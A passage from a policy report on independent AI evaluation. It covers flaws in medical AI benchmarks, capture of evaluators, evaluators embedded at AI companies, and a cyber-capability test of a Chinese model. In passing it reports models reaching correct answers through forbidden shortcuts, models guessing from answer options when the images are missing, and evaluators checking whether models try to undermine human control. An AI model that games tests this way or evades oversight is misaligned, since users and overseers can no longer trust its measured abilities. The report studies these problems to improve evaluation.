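None of the five tests mainly represents patients and the public. The project aimed to cover three groups (patients, health professionals and administrators) and three kinds of ability, but found suitable tests for only three of the nine combinations. The private test's 312 cases come from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have been trained on the originals even if it was not trained on the test itself.

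*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real hospital records with the names removed. A model has to search a patient's record and answer a question such as whether staff followed a treatment protocol. It can answer yes, no, that the record lacks the necessary information, or that the case is medically ambiguous. The best of 16 systems was right in 76.1% of the 750 cases. All the systems were too ready to give a definite answer when the record could not settle the question.

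The researchers also checked how the systems reached their answers. When they counted only correct answers reached without a forbidden shortcut, scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking changed. The worst-affected system had used a shortcut for about one in five of its correct answers. It might do much worse on records where the shortcut doesn't work.

Reading all 750 long records to decide the right answers would have taken doctors too much time. They wrote and checked instructions instead, and several AI models applied these to each record. A panel of clinicians then reviewed some of the cases without seeing the models' answers. This is a sensible way to save time, but it carries the same risk as judging a laboratory by the average of its peers. If the models that set the answers share a mistake with the model being tested, the mistake will count as correct.

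### High scores without looking at the picture

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tried a simple check on some of the leading models of 2025. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each with a short description of a patient and at least one image, and removed the images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | *New England Journal of Medicine*, with images | Without images | *JAMA*, with images | Without images |
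|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

A right answer without the image isn't necessarily suspicious, since a good description can be enough for a doctor too. But it means the *JAMA* questions measure very little about a model's ability to read medical images, despite the test's name.

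The researchers then chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, its score without images fell to 20%. The model had apparently been using the list of options as a clue, perhaps because it had seen the questions before or had learned which diagnoses tend to appear together.

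GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on these questions without images, mainly because it often declined to answer. The scoring counted every refusal as a mistake, although a doctor asked to read a missing X-ray should also decline.

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The new images may have been harder to interpret, which could explain part of the fall. The missing-image check avoids this problem and takes almost no effort. Laboratories run a similar check when they test a sample known to contain no virus.

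Few tests of medical AI include such precautions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) judged 56 of them against MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria. It found that 49 (88%) did nothing about contamination, 37 (66%) lacked sufficiently varied or representative data, and 25 (45%) did not account for safety and fairness in their design. A language model proposed the ratings, and three researchers corrected them using public documents. Some test makers may have taken precautions without describing them, but outsiders could not tell.

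### Microsoft's test against doctors

The most striking recent result comes from a developer. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. As Microsoft AI (2026) describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. They had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis, which is closer to a doctor's work than choosing from five options. Microsoft AI reports these shares of correct diagnoses:

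| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could use reference materials on the very hard cases. In a separate study that Microsoft released in June 2025, physicians could not look anything up and got about 20% of the journal's cases right, while MAI-DxO got up to 85.5%. The newer comparison is fairer because it allowed reference materials, and the system still had a very large lead.

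The hard cases favour a system with broad knowledge. The journal publishes them because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are therefore a better guide to ordinary medicine. The lead on those was 33 percentage points, by Microsoft's figures, compared with 47 on the hard cases. A simulation also leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as noticing that a patient looks unwell or has misunderstood a question.

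Microsoft both built the system and ran the comparison, so the study resembles the evidence in a manufacturer's product dossier more than an evaluation by one of WHO's listed laboratories. It gives a hospital good reason to take the system seriously, but a hospital choosing between several companies' products needs someone to test them all on cases that none of the companies selected.

### The plan for assurance laboratories

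The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of hospitals, technology companies and researchers, proposed a network of "assurance laboratories" that would test companies' products on data from different groups of patients and report the results publicly. Several of its leaders and two federal officials described the idea in *JAMA* in December 2023. Hospitals that could not afford to test AI themselves would benefit most.

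The plan soon met political opposition. In 2024 Republican members of Congress questioned the coalition's influence on the FDA and the role of its large members, which included Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic. Some of these organisations develop AI products, and critics feared that they would be judging smaller competitors. In 2025 officials in the new administration publicly distanced themselves from the coalition.

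There was also a practical objection that many of the likely laboratories were in leading university hospitals, and a product that works there may fail in a small rural hospital with different patients and equipment. The tuberculosis results support this objection as it applies to a product's threshold. They do less to undermine central testing in general, since the comparisons identified products weak enough for any buyer to avoid.

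The coalition moved towards advice and disclosure. It published a standard "model card", on which a developer states what a product is for and how well it performed. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on choosing and monitoring AI tools. Local monitoring can catch problems that a central laboratory would miss. But if hospitals each use their own patients and methods, their results may be as hard to compare as COVID-19 antibody results were before the common unit.

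### Why the diagnostic schemes still reach further

In March 2021, WHO's prequalified list had 103 diagnostics for a range of diseases. WHO has so far approved six medical AI products, all for tuberculosis. Evaluators could assess the tuberculosis software because they had a narrow task, a laboratory test to establish the right answer, and images that the developers had never seen. Most medical uses of AI lack at least one of these. For example, no laboratory test can establish whether a chatbot reassured a worried parent appropriately, so evaluators have to rely on doctors' opinions, which differ.

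The buyers also differ. A few international agencies pay for a large share of the malaria and HIV tests used in poorer countries, so one list of approved tests can influence many purchases. Hospitals in rich countries mostly choose their own software, and many patients use a general chatbot. A similar list for AI would have little effect on their choices unless an insurer, a regulator or the company that runs the chatbot acted on it.

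Medical AI also changes faster than the existing schemes can respond. Nearly four years passed between WHO's search for someone to write the requirements for tuberculosis software and the start of the pilot. HealthBench could no longer separate leading models less than two years after its release. Slow preparation does less harm for X-ray software, because the same images and laboratory results can still be used to test new versions. A test for general chatbots that took four years to agree on would probably need replacing by the time it was ready.

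## Who should run and pay for shared AI evaluation, and how could it be captured?

A shared AI evaluator's verdict could be worth billions of dollars to a developer, and governments would have their own reasons to care about it. An evaluator is captured when its work is skewed towards the interests of those it tests, its funders or a government. This can happen without bribery, since an evaluator who needs a company's permission to return next year might soften a criticism without being asked.

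### A certifier chosen by its customer

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants in dozens of countries until 2010. European law let a manufacturer choose and pay a private certifier, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or tested an implant. PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women or more had received PIP implants.

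TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, though they had to act on signs of a fault. A Paris appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Nobody has shown that its auditors ignored the fraud to keep a client, so the case is stronger evidence against announcing visits in advance than against having manufacturers pay their certifiers. EU rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years.

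Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the rest to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the central fund may explain only part of the effect.

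A company that can choose its tester has an advantage even if every tester is honest, just as a developer gains by publishing only the best of many variants. If five evaluators' scores for one model vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score will overstate the model's performance by about 3.5 points on average. For diagnostic tests, WHO can prevent this by choosing the laboratory itself.

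### A test paid for by a developer

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when earlier models had solved under 2%. On the same day, Epoch AI, which created the test, disclosed that OpenAI had paid for it. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions, though Epoch withheld a separate set and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the rest. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

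When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, the model solved about 10% of the problems. That gap does not show that OpenAI misused the problems, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had updated the test. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not rule it out, and a contract that readers had not known about made an impressive result less convincing.

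### Evaluators inside the companies

Anyone can buy a malaria kit and test it, and evaluators can test a public AI model in much the same way. But only the developer can let outsiders examine a model that is still in training, or one that only its own staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, had been preparing to do this kind of work, so it stood to gain from the argument. The point about timing is still strong, and testing models that early makes evaluators depend on the companies they examine.

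In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began with a team from METR, which it compared to the examiners regulators place inside banks. The team's six members have company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require certain redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

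OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
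|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic (six people) | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what its staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce, at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
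| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one very large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI and controls the wording of its report. But OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant each request for more access, and sees the report before release. Transluce says its access is not like an employee's. It plans to publish which requests OpenAI refused, and it can say whether redactions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In diagnostics, WHO itself writes the final report on a test kit.

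Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from removing a finding just because it is unfavourable, but redactions can still leave readers with little evidence to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR's report on an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, says that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The later assessment probably lost more evidence because it came closer to trade secrets. Such redactions are a concern because a company's most secret work may also be its most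 dangerous.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It said evaluators can also ask to speak to other employees.

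Some evaluators have commercial ties to the companies. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic's evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines or depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two announced a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, so Accenture gains if customers trust Claude.

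### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, about five weeks before it named its evaluators, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it could not work without a high degree of trust. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the three had disclosed.

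Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

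Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even a well-meant one. But an evaluator relies on employees to point out what it has missed, and the dismissals could make other employees more cautious whatever the reason for them, as the researchers said they feared. An agreed rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both sides, because employees would know the limits and the company could not add new ones afterwards.

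### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot hold the company to account. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would have to withdraw from examining Anthropic. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at any time, which a bank cannot do to a government examiner.

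METR's published work is the best evidence against capture. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish this. Still, the review covered a document, and an evaluator might be slower to criticise a company when a harsh finding could delay a valuable product. METR's independence also rests partly on the character of the people who work there now. Neither their character nor METR's record would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. Only a law or a binding contract could do that, so Gyges's point about revocable access seems the hardest to answer.

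Publishing more evidence would make it easier to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, a developer can hire a lenient evaluator and few people will notice. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), written by a METR staff member in a personal capacity, argues that outside scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view. Cotra also warns that talk of "auditing" is premature, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules, but AI evaluators have no equivalent rules.

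### A Chinese model and two Western evaluators

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except for the American score on the first test, which comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

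| | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 steps | 28.5 steps |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If Kimi K3 had even a 10% probability of fully succeeding at each ExploitBench task, it would have no full successes in 41 tasks only about 1% of the time (0.9⁴¹ = 0.013).

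The result is narrower than the headline finding that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the best models. The two bodies ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 of that benchmark's tasks concern the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the public gets the versions with safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and the report has no matching result for the American models with their safeguards on.

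The evaluators published these limits and reported that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, so it is hard to accuse them of hiding inconvenient facts. Their choice of comparison is more open to question, because they charted the progress of American models against Chinese ones and did not name the American models in the main results. Anyone can repeat the tests on Kimi K3 if Moonshot released its weights as planned, but no outsider can repeat them on the American models with safeguards off.

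An American official could also cite a low hacking score as proof that the United States is ahead, while Moonshot could cite the same score as proof that its model is less dangerous. Shen presents it as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about Chinese AI.

Officials had been far less restrained the year before. When CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American AI clearly dominates and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even if the scores were accurate, a Chinese ministry is unlikely to trust measurements from an agency whose minister uses them to advertise American products.

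### Who writes the rules?

A company can also shape an evaluation before it begins by helping to decide what evaluators look for. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wants outside evaluators to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives companies time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it. That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but a company could also use the delay to release a model before unfavorable findings are published.

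OpenAI knows its systems well, so its suggestions are likely to be useful. The risk is that they become the standard because nobody else has written one. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Universities, charities and small firms often cannot afford to send staff to years of meetings, as large firms can.

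Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. These range from something like today's short tests with limited access to a level that would be reliable enough for countries to use in enforcing a treaty.

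A scale like AVERI's would let readers distinguish a six-week visit from a permanent team with full access, even if companies advertise both as an "independent evaluation". Evaluators have a conflict of interest too, since a standard that demands deep access creates work for the few organisations able to do such evaluations. AVERI does not plan to carry out audits itself, which reduces that conflict.

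### Five possible hosts

A shared body would need a home, and each of the obvious candidates depends on someone:

| Host | Funding | Legitimacy | Expertise | Access to models | Most likely source of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National measurement institute, such as NIST | Taxes | High at home, low in rival countries | Strong in measurement | Good for companies based there | Its own government |
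| Network of government institutes | Taxes from several countries | Wider, but limited to members | Shared between members | Best for members with large AI companies | The most powerful members |
| UN agency | Countries' contributions and donors | Widest | Would have to recruit it | None unless governments or companies grant it | Large donors and powerful countries |
| Industry consortium | Members' fees | Low among the industry's critics | Strong | Potentially the best | The largest members |
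| Independent nonprofit, such as METR | Donations | Depends on its reputation | Strong, but few staff | Developers can withdraw it | The companies that grant access, and donors |

NIST has more than a century of experience in measurement and has already begun testing models on hidden data. But its priorities can change with the US government, and a laboratory in Kenya or Brazil would have no say in such a change. For example, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the new administration renamed it and directed it more towards innovation and national security.

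A network spreads that risk. If one member's government loses interest or pressures its institute, the others can carry on and repeat the work. The existing network of institutes has also gained practical experience from its joint tests. But China is not a member, and most members have no company that builds leading models, so they would depend on the United States and the UK for access.

A UN agency could include China and the poorer countries, but it would be exposed to political pressure. The World Bank, which is part of the UN system, used to publish an annual ranking of how easy it was to do business in each country. In 2021, an outside investigation found that staff had changed China's data in 2017 under pressure from senior managers, at a time when the bank's leaders were seeking more money from member countries. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 report. The bank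 abandoned the ranking. One lesson is that publishing a single ranking gives every country a reason to put pressure on the body that produces it.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety test, shows that companies can agree on a common method and pay for it. A consortium can also move quickly. But it grades its own members, and a developer that expects a bad grade may use its vote or leave. The Coalition for Health AI lost political support in the United States partly because its members included large technology companies and it might have judged their smaller rivals.

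Money seems to be a smaller obstacle for nonprofits than their size suggests. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that the yearly budget of WHO's whole prequalification programme was roughly half that amount. But donations are less predictable than taxes, and some donors made their fortunes in AI companies. A small organisation is also a tempting target for hackers. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

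Funding from several sources in fixed amounts would make any of these hosts harder to influence. For example, a body that receives $4 million a year from each of ten payers can withstand any one payer's threat to withdraw, but if one payer contributes $20 million of the $40 million total, its withdrawal could close half the programme.

### Why would developers submit?

A developer might volunteer its models for testing because a good result helps it sell them. No buyer of AI has as much influence as donors had over the makers of malaria kits, but governments could start by buying only models that an approved evaluator has tested. Insurers could charge less to hospitals or banks that use such models. A result that many countries accept would also save a developer from repeating similar tests in each of them.

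Laws can apply to companies that would rather not volunteer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Under a voluntary code accompanying the Act, developers are expected to use outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. California's less demanding 2025 law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to hire any.

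The main national commitment in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November programme as fulfilling that pledge. On 3 December the White House set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

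On this schedule, the auditors are in place a month before the standards they might be expected to check. Each company also appears to hire its own auditor, as PIP did. The Accord could still matter a great deal, because it commits six of the most important companies to the principle of outside scrutiny. A later agreement could give them a common standard and have someone else choose their auditors.

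### Would other countries accept the results?

Rival countries already trust one another's measurements in other fields. Since 1999, national measurement institutes, including those of the United States and China, have recognised one another's calibration certificates for quantities such as mass and voltage. Each institute must take part in interlaboratory comparisons, have its methods reviewed by experts from other institutes, and publish the results. China can therefore check an American institute's record rather than take its certificates on faith. A similar arrangement for AI would be harder because, unlike comparing kilogram weights, comparing AI systems could reveal trade secrets, and people fear that AI could attack infrastructure such as power grids.

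On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. A developer could therefore decide that testing is not appropriate for its model and still say it had complied with the agreement. The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

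Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to complete the work. The UN's international scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members, reviews existing research and does not test models. It could still help countries agree on what a test result means, because that requires no access to secret systems.

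The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all the leading models. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China, in its account, mentioned keeping AI under human control.

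Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's government examine its best models. But an American and a Chinese institute could start by each testing the same two open-weight models, one from each country, by the same published method. Neither would have to reveal anything secret. If their results agreed, both sides would have some reason to believe later results, and if not, they could look for the cause together.

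### One body or several?

A single body would have advantages. It could bring together the few people who know how to evaluate the strongest models, and a developer would rather explain its systems once than six times. Fewer people would see the hidden questions. A single evaluator could also refuse bad terms. When several evaluators compete for access, a company can choose whichever one asks for least, and the strict ones may never get access.

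But if every country relied on one body's tests, they would also share its blind spots. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they use different methods and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If evaluators all use the same test set, a gap in it could make them all miss the same problem 20% of the time. WHO's malaria panel had such a gap for years, while buyers around the world relied on the same scores. Costa's audit found that AI evaluation already relies heavily on METR's measurements. Developers also learn what a dominant test rewards and train their models to do well on it.

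A large international body would probably be slow. WHO took years to prepare its assessment of tuberculosis software, even though it did not need dozens of governments to approve each test. Smaller evaluators can try a new method within weeks and drop it if it fails.

Shared evaluation would also depend on one body's survival. A single theft could expose all its hidden questions, and a dispute with one government could take away much of its funding. The United States left WHO in January 2026, and WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

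These objections apply mainly to testing. They are much weaker for what evaluators need to share, such as a frozen reference model, graded answers and rules for reporting results, because two rival scales would defeat the purpose of a shared one. WHO divides its work this way, with one committee setting each International Unit and laboratories in many countries measuring with it.
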